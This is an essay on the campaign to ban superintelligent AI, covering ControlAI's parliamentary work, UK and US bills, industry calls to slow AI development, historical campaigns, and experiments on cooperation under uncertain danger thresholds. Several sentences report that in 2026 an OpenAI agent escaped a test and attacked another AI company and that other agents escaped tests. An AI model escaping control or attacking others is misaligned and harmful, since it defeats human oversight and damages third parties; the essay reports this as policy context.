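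The authors disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that collaborates with ControlAI, and that they let ControlAI comment on a draft. A more serious limitation is that they compared ControlAI with well-known and fairly successful campaigns, none of them about AI. To test whether a blunt message about extinction wins more support than a moderate one, they would have needed a team that gave similar lawmakers a moderate message about AI. Their comparison shows that ControlAI recruits quickly for a small group, but the reason could be its message, its persistence or the skill of its staff.

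### Were the experts wrong about "extinction"?

ControlAI's Gabriel Alfour claims that policy experts told the group politicians would not be receptive to talk of extinction, superintelligence or binding regulation, and that some recommended working on current harms instead. He says the signatures prove the experts wrong. In Parliament, the first staffers and MPs to see the statement also told García Martínez that nobody would sign anything with "extinction" in it.

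That prediction was clearly false, and it gave organisations that believed it a reason to hide their main concern. García Martínez concludes that campaigners should ask how many people discouraging feedback comes from, and should demand much more evidence before changing a core message than before changing a detail. This is sensible advice if the message works, but it would also lead campaigners with a failing message to stick with it for longer.

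Alfour's critics replied that he claimed more than his evidence supports. One commenter argued that briefings and signatures are weak evidence of influence, and that a better sign would be politicians making the danger of an AI takeover one of their main issues. The commenter was also unimpressed by two debates in the House of Lords, which has limited power and discusses several subjects every working day. But the head of a French group that does similar work was impressed by ControlAI's results.

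The argument also depends on what the experts recommended. If they told ControlAI to campaign on deepfakes instead, even this critic thinks they were wrong. If they recommended better tests of AI models and more support for the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that does such testing, the signatures don't show which approach works better, because nobody has compared what the two achieved. Alfour also argues that, whatever the results, people who work on AI policy and believe in the extinction risk ought to say so because it is honest.

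The signatories also want different things, as did those of the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed that success for her would be formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, with guardrails, as well as serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities.

### From signatures to bills

The campaign moved from statements to legislation during 2026. The House of Lords debated the subject twice in January. In the first debate (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 8th January 2026*, 2026), Lord Fairfax feared that the country might have only about five years to protect itself. In the second (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 29th January 2026*, 2026), a speaker pointed to the Warnock committee, which in the 1980s proposed banning experiments on human embryos beyond 14 days, before scientists could keep embryos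 alive that long. It's a good precedent for a simple limit set in advance, and Parliament put it into law. But the proposal came from an official inquiry set up to advise the government, which gave it a route into law that an outside campaign lacks.

In March, Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill with ControlAI's help. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says that more than ten MPs from several parties support it, and that it could put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time. The Commons had not considered the amendment by early May.

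On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill for the ban, using a procedure that lets a backbench MP make a short speech proposing a new law. ControlAI wrote the bill. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, it would prohibit systems that can seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading human authorities. It would also create criminal offences and require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

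An earlier draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, shows how much detail the short demand leaves out. Under the draft, prosecutors could act before a superintelligence exists. It lists four warning skills: carrying out cyberattacks, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. If a developer's work materially improved one of these, the court would presume that the work carried a substantial risk of producing superintelligence. The developer would be guilty if they ignored that risk or went ahead when a reasonable person would not have.

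The draft also makes it a crime to pursue automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of improving AI without a person approving each important stage. Leading companies already give AI a growing share of their research, so this clause could affect them long before anyone built a superintelligence. An individual could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would normally have to order the model destroyed. Some supporters of the slogan might well hesitate at these terms, though people who think the danger is close would probably consider them necessary.

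Three days after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support it and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that they came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The letter is better evidence of support for a ban than the earlier, milder statement, because its signatories asked for one. Fewer politicians signed it than the 93 at Westminster who had signed the statement by May, though some may not have seen the letter in time.

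The government declined to back Sobel's bill, calling it the wrong approach, but said it was "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). A month later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was still struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover. Bills like Sobel's rarely pass without government support. In his article for PoliticsHome, Sobel argues that his proposal will compel the government to reckon with the threat, which is a more modest aim than passing the bill.

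The bill's second reading, the first real debate on its principles, was due on 13 November. On 19 November, the Welsh MP Ben Lake was due to open a Commons debate and ask the government to restrict superintelligence and introduce binding rules. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes it as the first debate on the subject in the main chamber, although Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, had expected Lake to make the same case in the Commons on 26 October. Lake was still asking for the rules that the campaign's statement had demanded two years earlier.

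Attention had grown much stronger meanwhile. Burnham had given his AI minister a seat at cabinet meetings and said that Britain was "uniquely positioned" to broker international cooperation. It's hard to say how much of this ControlAI caused. In July an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and attacked another AI company, and by November several companies had disclosed similar behaviour. These incidents would have worried ministers even without a campaign, but ControlAI had already briefed a hundred politicians and was well placed to explain them.

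In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) treats this bill and Sobel's as parts of one push. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), by ControlAI's head, calls for governments to act. But the two bills' demands are not quite the same. Food & Water Watch's *Congress*, a petition for the American bill, says the bill would prevent superintelligence and also pause advanced AI until sufficient safety mechanisms exist. Such a pause would affect systems well below superintelligence and end once those mechanisms exist.

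The American bill also has a narrower political base. Sobel's supporters include Conservatives, Liberal Democrats and Scottish nationalists as well as Labour politicians. Sanders and Casar are both on the left, and Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, describes the bill as a progressive cause, which Sanders wanted candidates to raise before the midterm elections. This association with the left could win the issue energetic supporters, but it could also lead Republicans to see it as the other side's cause.

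Pinsent Masons thought in September that the American bill was unlikely to advance, because Republicans controlled Congress and the bill contradicts the Trump administration's policy of promoting AI. The Democrats' victory in the November midterms may improve the chances of a hearing, but the president could still veto the bill. If the current Congress doesn't pass it before the new one meets in January 2027, the bill lapses and its sponsors have to start again. Neither country has enacted a ban.

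### A milder request from inside the companies

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The request is clear but doesn't specify an endgame. Someone who wants a permanent ban and someone who wants to reach superintelligence carefully could both sign the letter, because both would need a way to slow down.

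Company heads soon made similar requests. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed a law for the leading developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

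So the milder request reached people with much more direct power over AI development. Sobel's supporters can make speeches and ask ministers to act, whereas the four company heads decide what some of the largest developers build. The AI industry also had far more access to ministers. According to lgonza, the industry and its allies had at least 530 documented meetings with UK ministers about AI between late 2024 and late 2025, while ControlAI had about one. These figures leave out most of ControlAI's work, which was with backbenchers and peers, who don't run the government.

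The letter's mild demand may not be why it got attention. The employees who signed it work for the companies concerned, and company heads have good reasons to listen to staff who are hard to replace. A letter from the same people demanding a ban might also have got attention. The timing also doesn't show that the letter changed anyone's mind, since the summer's incidents gave company heads their own reasons to worry.

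The company heads' calls had produced no enacted rule by early December, and neither had the employees' letter or the campaign for a ban. Each company head could slow his own company without waiting for a law, but they asked for rules that would slow everyone. They may have been sincere, because a company that slows down alone could lose customers and staff to its rivals. They may also expect to benefit from the rules. In Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes its rules to suit itself.

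### Do radical demands help moderates?

Advocates of a ban could claim some credit for the milder proposals. A 90-day wait sounds modest next to life imprisonment for building superintelligence, so a government that rejects the ban may find the wait easier to accept. Sociologists call this a radical flank effect. It can also hurt the milder proposals, if people associate everyone who worries about AI with the most extreme demand.

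Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions*, ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and a more radical one in the same movement. The researchers varied the radical group's agenda and tactics separately and kept the moderate group's description the same.

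The radical group increased support for the moderates when it destroyed property or used violence. Participants then saw the moderates as less radical by comparison and identified with them more. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect. This is evidence against the hope that demanding a ban will make lighter regulation look attractive, because ControlAI combines a radical demand with very polite tactics. But participants were judging groups they had just read about, and politicians bargaining over a bill may behave differently.

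Schifeling and Hoffman (2019), in *Bill McKibben's Influence on U.S. Climate Change Discourse*, found a more encouraging result in press coverage. McKibben and his group, 350.org, demanded that universities sell their investments in fossil fuels. The demand made limited headway in the debate, but previously marginal ideas, such as a carbon tax, gained attention and legitimacy. This case is closer to that of a ban, because the radical element was mainly the demand. But the study tracked a public debate over several years without a comparison group, so something else could have raised interest in a carbon tax. The United States also didn't adopt a national carbon tax.

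An experiment by Cialdini, Vincent and colleagues (1975) gives another reason to doubt that the contrast will work by itself. The experimenters asked students to spend two years as unpaid counsellors for young offenders, and everyone refused. They then asked the same students to take some of the young people to the zoo for two hours. Half agreed, compared with about 17% of students who heard only the smaller request. The effect disappeared when a different person made the second request, which suggests that the students were responding to a concession. The result may not carry over to AI law, but if politicians respond in a similar way, ControlAI would gain most from the contrast by offering a compromise itself. Sobel's emergency shutdown power could serve as that compromise, although he proposed it six months before the ban.

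A stricter demand seems to win less support from voters, but still a majority. In *US Public Opinion of AI Policy and Risk* (2023), the research group Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% of Americans would support a pause on some kinds of AI research and 25% would oppose it. In the same survey, 70% favoured regulating AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 21% opposed it. The two questions differed in more than strictness, and public opinion may have changed in the three years since. Even so, campaigners who ask for a pause may be accepting a smaller majority in return for a policy that would do more.

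### The case against a mass movement

In *Don't Build an AI Safety Movement* (2025), Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, advises against trying to turn public opinion like this into organised pressure. He thinks that if a movement depends on a few funders and professional staff, opponents will expose it as fake, and the damage will spread to experts whom officials trust. If it becomes genuinely popular, he expects its members to bring their own concerns and its founders to lose control of its demands. A movement that forms around jobs or dislike of technology companies may have little interest in the technical rules that would reduce the worst risks.

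Some later events fit this warning. About half of the people on PauseAI UK's record march came with a group concerned about present harms. Food & Water Watch, an environmental organisation, is petitioning for the Sanders-Casar bill. Its members may want fewer data centres whether or not superintelligence is dangerous, and they could lose interest in a treaty that let data centres keep growing under inspection.

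Organisers can reply that quiet expert advice hasn't won much either. Industry representatives outnumbered everyone else by almost nine to one in AI meetings at the UK's technology department, and experts without voters behind them have little to counter that with. lgonza also points out that the successful British campaigns had built public support. Organisers can also argue that people will be angry about AI anyway, and that if those who understand the extinction risk stay away, others will direct that anger.

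These replies show that public pressure can be useful, but they don't address Leicht's point about control. A single clear demand might be the best answer to it, since members can check whether their leaders still support a ban, and newcomers know what they are joining. But it would protect the slogan better than the details. Very few people will march for a particular definition of automated AI research, and much of the ControlAI draft's effect depends on such definitions.

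### The nuclear freeze

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze in the 1980s had a demand almost as short as "ban superintelligence". Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, wrote its founding document in 1980. She proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft meant to carry them.

The demand was clear without being extreme. Neither country would have to disarm or stop alone, and voters could understand it without knowing anything about missiles. Peace groups that had been working on separate weapons and treaties could all support it. In that respect it was closer to *Pacing the Frontier* than to a permanent ban, though much easier to express in a slogan.

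The nuclear freeze campaign mobilised people on a scale that no AI campaign has approached. More than 150 town meetings in Vermont endorsed the freeze in March 1982. In June, up to a million people, by organisers' and journalists' estimates, gathered in New York to support it and other calls for disarmament. That autumn, ten states held votes on a freeze, and nine approved it. Millions of people voted, but the results were advisory because states can't make nuclear policy.

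The House of Representatives rejected a nuclear freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982 and passed one by 278 to 149 in May 1983. By then its supporters had accepted amendments that weakened it, and it would not have bound the president. Later that month, the House voted to release money for the MX, a new nuclear missile that a freeze would have stopped. Some members evidently voted for the freeze to please their constituents and then voted for the missile as well. The Senate set the freeze aside in October by 58 votes to 40. In 1984 Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it.

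The United States never adopted the freeze, but the campaign probably did influence policy. Reagan opened talks with the Soviet Union on long-range weapons in June 1982, at the height of the protests. Jeffrey Knopf, in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), argues that public pressure helped lead his administration to negotiate. In 1987 the two countries agreed to destroy their intermediate-range ground-based missiles, which went further than a freeze would have. It's harder to credit the American campaign with that treaty, because Reagan had proposed eliminating such missiles in 1981, under pressure from protests in Europe, and the agreement became possible only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power.

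David Meyer's history of the campaign, *A Winter of Discontent* (1990), describes how politicians adopted the word "freeze", attached it to more conventional arms control, and gave the public the impression that somebody was dealing with the problem. The same could happen to a campaign for an AI ban if a government announced support for "preventing superintelligence" and then passed only a reporting requirement. ControlAI's detailed bill offers some protection, since anyone can compare a weaker law with it.

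The binding rules from this period were much narrower than the campaign's demand. In 1985 Congress limited the MX to 50 missiles, half the number Reagan wanted, and stopped the armed forces from testing anti-satellite weapons against objects in space. Arms-control groups in Washington had lobbied for both limits, and their work was easier because so many members of Congress had recently heard from voters about the freeze. Congress could impose these limits through its control of the defence budget, without Soviet agreement.

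## When does a shared goal align actors who do not trust each other?

The company heads who called for a slowdown in 2026 wanted rules that would also bind their rivals. One might insist on this because he expects to gain by racing ahead while the others hold back. Another might be willing to hold back but fear that the others won't. A shared goal can greatly reduce that fear, but it can do very little to reduce the temptation to race ahead.

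### Temptation and mistrust

Game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on what others decide, use a different model for each of these problems. In a prisoner's dilemma, each actor does better by not contributing, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all contributed. Benefiting from others' contributions without making any is called free-riding. In a coordination game, each actor wants to contribute if enough others will.

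Two hypothetical AI developers, A and B, each decide whether to hold back or race. The scores below are invented, and higher is better.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | A 3, B 3 | A 3, B 3 |
| A races alone | A 4, B 0 | A 2, B 0 |
| B races alone | A 0, B 4 | A 0, B 2 |
| Both race | A 1, B 1 | A 1, B 1 |

The games differ only in what a developer gets from racing alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing whether B holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). B reasons the same way, so both race and each get 1.

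In the coordination game, each developer does best by doing whatever the other does. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, outcomes that neither developer can improve on by changing its own choice alone. Both hold back in one, and both race in the other. Both developers prefer the one where they hold back, but they will race if each expects the other to.

Suppose A announces, "Let's both hold back." In the coordination game, B has good reason to believe this, because A would only hurt itself by racing once B holds back. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would gain by persuading B to hold back and then racing. The goal and the announcement are the same in both games, but A wants to keep its word only in the coordination game.

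A goal can help people coordinate even if it is no better than the alternatives. Two friends who lose each other in a railway station will probably both walk to the main clock. The clock stands out, so each expects the other to think of it, even though the ticket office would work just as well as a meeting place. Such an option is called a focal point. An international ban on superintelligence could be one too, if people who would accept several different agreements expect everyone else to settle on a ban.

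It also has to be public. If A and B each receive a private report that racing would be a disaster, both may want to hold back, but A doesn't know whether B has read it and may race to be safe. Even if A finds out that B has read it, B may not know that A knows. A public announcement that both attend removes this doubt and every further one like it, because it creates common knowledge. ControlAI wanted such common knowledge among lawmakers.

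### A danger line that everyone knows

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) created both kinds of game in a laboratory by changing what the players knew. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg to play in groups of ten. The researchers had climate change in mind but didn't tell the players.

Each of ten players could give up to 20 poker chips to a joint project. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the other ten cost €1 each, so giving all 20 cost €11. Every chip given paid €0.05 to each player. But if the group's total fell below a threshold, a disaster cost every player a large sum, €15 in the basic version.

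Without the disaster, this would be a prisoner's dilemma. Contributing a cheap chip costs a player €0.10 and returns only €0.05 to that player, although the group as a whole gains €0.50.

Each player first proposed a total contribution for the group and pledged a number of their own chips. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges, which were not binding. The players then chose their contributions at the same time. They played for real money only once, after five practice rounds in changing groups.

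If the threshold is 150 chips, the fair share for each of the ten players is 15. When all ten give 15, each pays €6 and receives €7.50, a net gain of €1.50. If one player gives nothing while the other nine give 15, the group falls short. The free-rider receives €6.75 but loses €15 to the disaster, a net loss of €8.25.

The group can still fail. If nobody else gives anything, a player who gives 15 loses €20.25, while one who gives nothing loses €15. So this is a coordination game, and each player needs to believe that the others will contribute.

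Barrett and Dannenberg ran four versions of the game, with ten groups in each. In the first, players knew both the threshold and the loss. In the second, they knew the threshold, but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In the third, they knew the loss, but the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, with every value equally likely. In the fourth, they knew neither. A computerised spinning wheel settled the unknown values after everyone had contributed.

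| Threshold | Loss | Average proposal for the group | Average group contribution | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10–20 | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100–200 | €15 | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | €10–20 | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

With a known threshold, 18 of the 20 groups avoided disaster. About half of the players gave exactly 15 chips, the obvious focal point, and 98% gave at least what they had pledged. The other two groups each failed because one player gave far less than promised.

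In *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) tested how much communication helped in a similar game with 580 students in Vienna. The students first chose in silence and then, in new groups, after exchanging proposals and pledges. With a known threshold of 150, the success rate rose from 30% to 60%. In a version where every player had to give at least 15, it rose from 30% to 90%. The silent round always came first, so practice could explain some of the improvement, although the players didn't learn the results between rounds. This is good evidence for advocates of a shared goal, because players who already knew the threshold did much better once they could tell one another what they meant to do.

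### When nobody knows where the line is

When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, the group is sure to avoid disaster only if everyone gives all 20 chips. Each player then pays €11 and receives €10, a net loss of €1. A player who gives only the ten cheap chips while the others give 20 pays €1 and receives €9.50. The group's total falls to 190, which creates a 10% chance of disaster. That risk costs the player €1.50 on average, leaving an expected gain of €7.

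If all ten players give in to the temptation to withhold chips, the group contributes only 100 and disaster is practically certain, so each player loses €11. At that point even the cheap chips aren't worth contributing, because keeping one hardly changes the risk. Not knowing the threshold therefore turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma, although the disaster is as bad as before. A player who withholds a fair share saves a lot of money and adds only a small risk, whereas with a known threshold the same choice would trigger the whole loss.

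The players gave more than purely selfish people would have, but not nearly enough. About 30% gave nothing, and a slightly larger share gave only the ten cheap chips. In 16 of the 20 groups, disaster was certain. In the other four it was 80% to 93% likely, and the spin of the wheel brought disaster to all of them.

These groups also set a target, and it was higher than the one in the groups that succeeded. They proposed about 166 chips on average, pledged nearly 160 between them, and gave less than 80. Some players said afterwards that they had proposed less than the safe total of 200 because they thought a lower figure would be more credible and would lead the others to give more. Most then gave less than they had pledged. Announcing a target does not replace knowing where the danger lies, because nothing in particular happens to a group that falls slightly short of its own target.

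Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm. This is encouraging, since people who worry about AI disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be. But even the smallest possible loss in the experiment, €10, was enough to make contributing worthwhile. (With the threshold at 150 and everyone else giving 15, a player does better by giving 15 whenever the loss is more than €5.25.) The result is therefore weak evidence about how a company head who thinks the danger is imaginary would act.

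### How much uncertainty cooperation survives

Nobody will know a real danger threshold exactly, so it matters how close an estimate has to be. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated this for their game. Suppose everyone is giving enough to be safe, and one player considers keeping a single expensive chip. The player would save €1 and forgo the €0.05 return, for a gain of €0.95, but would also raise the chance of the €15 loss. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of *R* chips, that added risk costs the player 15/*R* euros on average. Giving the chip is worthwhile only if 15/*R* is at least 0.95, so *R* can be at most about 15.8.

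They tested this with five thresholds, each averaging 150, and ten groups per threshold. The results for the known threshold and the widest range match those from 2012, apparently because they come from the same groups, so only the middle three rows are new evidence.

| Threshold | Players who gave at least what they pledged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 98% | 8 of 10 groups avoided disaster |
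| 145–155 | 80% | 4 of 10 were certain to avoid it, and the rest had at least a 30% chance |
| 140–160 | 55% | No group avoided it |
| 135–165 | 46% | No group avoided it |
| 100–200 | 18% | One group had a 7% chance of avoiding it |

Cooperation broke down somewhere between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, as the calculation predicts. The exact figure applies only to this game, since it depends on the prices and the loss. In other settings too, uncertainty does more damage to cooperation when actors give up more by holding back, and less when the disaster is worse.

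The Vienna experiment casts doubt on how general the collapse is. With a threshold between 100 and 200, Carlsson and colleagues found that groups had a 50% chance of success on average, against 60% with a known threshold, and the difference was not statistically significant. Players mostly kept their pledges. The researchers suggest that players in Magdeburg may have learned from the practice rounds that others break their word, but they aren't sure. Another possible reason is that the expensive chips in Vienna cost only €0.50. In the range from 100 to 200, keeping one gained a player about €0.30, compared with €0.80 in Magdeburg. Either way, people can still cooperate under a lot of uncertainty if they have only a modest amount to gain by defecting and expect others to keep their promises.

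Uncertainty about the threshold sharply reduced success in the weakest-link version of the game, where every player had to reach the threshold individually and nobody could make up for anyone else. The success rate was 90% when players knew they each had to give 15, 46% when the requirement could be anywhere from 14 to 16, and only 15% when it could be anywhere from 10 to 20. Average contributions hardly changed, but with the widest range about 5% of players gave nothing, which is enough to make many groups of ten fail.

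In theory, this game should have been easier than the ordinary one. Any one player can make the group fail, so nobody gains by cutting back if all the others contribute, and it is still a coordination game despite the uncertainty. Most players were cooperative, but a contribution is wasted unless all nine other players also contribute.

All of these players knew the odds. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which some players didn't. Groups of six contributed money over ten rounds and lost 90% of what they had left if they missed the threshold. All ten groups that knew the threshold, €120, reached it. When the threshold could be anything from €0 to €240 and players knew the odds, two of ten groups gave €120. In the version with the least information, players didn't know the odds, which a student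 in another room set by scattering balls over a blank grid without knowing the purpose. None of the ten groups in that version reached €120.

A group's early contributions mattered a lot when players knew so little. In the version with the scattered balls, the group that gave the least overall (€26) gave €6 in the first round, while the group that gave the most (€118) gave €14. Groups that shared the burden evenly also gave more. Early generosity may have inspired the others, but a group that happened to contain cooperative people would also start and finish well.

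### Would a warning help?

Some people expect governments to act once they are clearly warned that disaster is near. Hurlstone, White and Newell tested a version of this idea in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), using the same ten-round game with 240 people in Australia. Groups at first knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some groups unexpectedly learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132.

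The vaguer warning did not help, as groups that received it had a 38% chance of avoiding disaster, compared with 42% for groups that received no warning. The precise warning raised contributions in the second half, and groups that received it had a 61% chance of success. But with only ten groups in each version, the difference in success was not statistically significant. Groups that knew the threshold from the start had a 90% chance.

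(The 42% makes uncertainty look less harmful than it was in Magdeburg, but the games aren't comparable on this point. When the threshold might be close to zero, even a feeble effort has some chance of success.)

The groups with the precise warning also gave too little. Giving $132, or $22 each, would have made them completely safe, but only two groups in ten did so. Most aimed for about $120, the middle of the range, which saved about $2 per person but left a large risk of disaster.

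A warning may also reveal that the danger is closer than anyone thought. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (2026), by the same researchers, tested this kind of warning on 750 online players in groups of five, each group with 200 tokens in total. Some groups expected a threshold of around 100 tokens until halfway through, when they learned that it was around 150. They gave much more from then on, but only 28% of the groups with the vaguer warning and 36% of those with the precise one reached 150. Groups that had faced a higher and very uncertain threshold from the start did about as well, at 28%.

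Even groups that knew the threshold sometimes missed it when it was high. Every group reached a known threshold of 100 tokens, but only 64% reached one of 150, which required three-quarters of everything they had. An agreement to stop short of superintelligence might similarly require companies and states to give up most of what they hope to gain.

### Are AI developers in the same position?

It depends on whether the actors know where the danger begins, whether each would hold back if the others did, and whether each can see that the others are holding back.

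Nobody knows at what point people would lose control of AI. The 2025 statement leaves superintelligence undefined, and a company can't use the legal definition in the Sanders-Casar bill to tell how close it is to losing control of its systems. Researchers don't agree on the odds either, so the game with the scattered balls may be the closest match to this situation. When AI agents escaped from tests in 2026, the warning was vague by the standard of the experiments, because companies learned that their controls were failing but not how much more capable a system has to become before people can no longer stop it.

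Governments could agree on a precise limit anyway, such as the cap on the scale of AI training in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. It would be a useful focal point, and everyone would know what counted as a violation. But a company that trained a model slightly above the cap would probably suffer no harm and might make a lot of money. In the laboratory, a group that fell one chip short of a known threshold was penalized automatically, whereas governments would have to punish violations of a negotiated limit themselves.

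Advocates of a ban can reply that uncertainty is the best reason to stop well short of anywhere the line might be. They may well be right for the world as a whole, just as the players in Magdeburg would have done best as a group by giving all 200 chips. But no group did, and players who understood the danger still relied on others to give.

Whether a developer would hold back if the others did depends largely on what its leaders believe. Leaders who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, no matter who builds it, have nothing to gain from building it first, while those who think the risk is small and the winner will dominate the world for decades have a lot to gain. Campaigners may therefore do more for cooperation by persuading company heads and officials that the danger is real than by persuading them to endorse a goal, because people who believe in the danger would want to hold back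 when nobody else is racing. But campaigners would have to persuade nearly everyone who could build such a system, since a developer that would gladly hold back will still race if it believes that even one capable rival will.

Compliance is partly visible. The players in these experiments saw exactly what everyone had given, after every round in the ten-round games. Inspectors can find a large data centre and may be able to track the chips inside it, but it's much harder for them to detect when a research team discovers how to do more with the same chips. Visibility helps with both problems because it reassures developers who want to cooperate and lets others respond to cheating.

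Coordination was easier in the laboratory games than it would be among AI developers in three ways. Players who contributed less saved only a few euros, whereas an AI developer that races ahead may hope for enormous profits or military power. All the players believed in the disaster because the experimenters promised it. In most of the games, generous players could also make up for selfish ones. If a single superintelligence could destroy humanity, ten careful companies can't compensate for an eleventh that builds it, so the weakest-link game is a better model. Groups did very badly in that game when they were unsure what was required.

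But companies and states have options that the students lacked. They deal with one another for years and can withdraw cooperation from a partner that cheats. Only a few of them can train the most advanced models, so an agreement needs fewer members than a climate treaty does. A government can also remove the temptation to cheat among companies in its territory by setting high enough penalties, but no authority can do the same for the United States and China.

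### Signing if others sign

Fear of acting alone is easier to deal with. When Max Tegmark promoted the 2025 statement, he reported that someone at a leading AI company would have signed it but feared for his career. Tegmark invited employees in this position to email him a conditional offer: "I'll sign this if N others from my company do". They could choose five, ten or whatever number made them comfortable.

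Suppose eleven employees each offer to sign if ten others do. The organiser can then publish all eleven names at once, and nobody has to go first. If only ten people make the offer, he publishes nothing, and their employer never finds out. When people choose different numbers, he looks for the largest group in which everyone's condition holds. Six people who each require five others can sign together, even if a seventh requires twenty.

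This solves a coordination problem. It also creates common knowledge, because staff who thought they were alone in their doubts discover how many colleagues share them. But it depends on a trustworthy organiser, since a leaked list would expose the people who were most afraid, and it can't get anyone who disagrees with the statement to sign.

Companies could make similar promises about their behaviour, for example to delay a training run if named rivals did the same. This is harder than publishing a signature, because companies have to keep up the delay and be able to check that their rivals are doing so too. If they can check, a conditional promise might even deter a company from breaking the agreement, since it would expect its rivals to start racing again rather than let it race alone. But the rivals would have to notice quickly. If a few months of secret work were enough to gain a decisive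 lead, they would respond too late.

### Changing the incentives

Barrett and Dannenberg conclude from their experiments that negotiators shouldn't rely on fear of disaster. They recommend designing treaties so that countries want to join once enough others have, and mention trade restrictions and technical standards as ways to do this.

Their example of trade restrictions is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. It bans trade between members and non-members in CFCs, which damage the layer. As more countries joined, staying out meant losing more trading partners, until joining was the better choice even for countries that would have preferred to free-ride. The treaty also took effect only once a minimum number of countries had ratified it, so the first to ratify didn't have to bear the cost alone.

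A treaty on AI could do something similar by stopping members from selling advanced chips or cloud computing to countries that refuse to join. This would put pressure on a country that has to import them, but much less on one that makes its own chips or can retaliate by withholding something the members need. A government that already restricts chip sales to a rival has less left to threaten, though it could offer to lift the restrictions if the rival joins.

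Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, show that when the targets can retaliate, linking trade to another issue produces a coordination game at best and may leave the prisoner's dilemma in place. In the laboratory, they also compared a rule that let a single player impose the link on the whole group with one under which the link took effect only if enough players voted for it to make joining worthwhile for the rest. Players used the link more often under the first rule, but they coordinated more reliably and earned more overall under the second. For AI, this favours a jointly negotiated agreement over sanctions that one country imposes alone.

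Technical standards work if each user benefits from adopting what others have adopted. The MARPOL treaty reduced oil pollution at sea by requiring a new design for tankers. Coastal states could bar tankers that lacked it from their ports, so once enough states insisted on the design, shipowners needed it to do business. Port officials could also tell whether a ship complied by looking at it.

Some AI rules could spread like this. If most large markets accepted only models that had passed the same outside tests, developers everywhere would want to pass them. A limit on model capability is harder to spread this way because a developer that ignores it has a better product to sell. Buyers would have to refuse a product they want, whereas old-fashioned tankers offered their customers no special advantage.

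Negotiators may also reject a standard that would work because they hope for something better. In *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2015), groups of five voted on which game to play. In the prisoner's dilemma, players earned 10 each if all of them contributed, but a lone free-rider earned 13. In the alternative, free-riders earned 5 however many others contributed, and contributing was the better choice once three others did. When full cooperation in the alternative also earned players 10 each, every group soon switched to it. When it earned them only 8 each, half the groups stayed in the prisoner's dilemma to the end, and they earned less than the groups that switched, all of which cooperated fully.

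People committed to a complete ban on superintelligence could make the same mistake with a narrower agreement that countries would keep. But they could reasonably reply that the second-best option in the experiment was still worth 8, compared with 10 for the best, whereas an AI standard that everyone obeys may still be too weak to prevent a catastrophe.

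## Does naming one endgame unite the field or split it?

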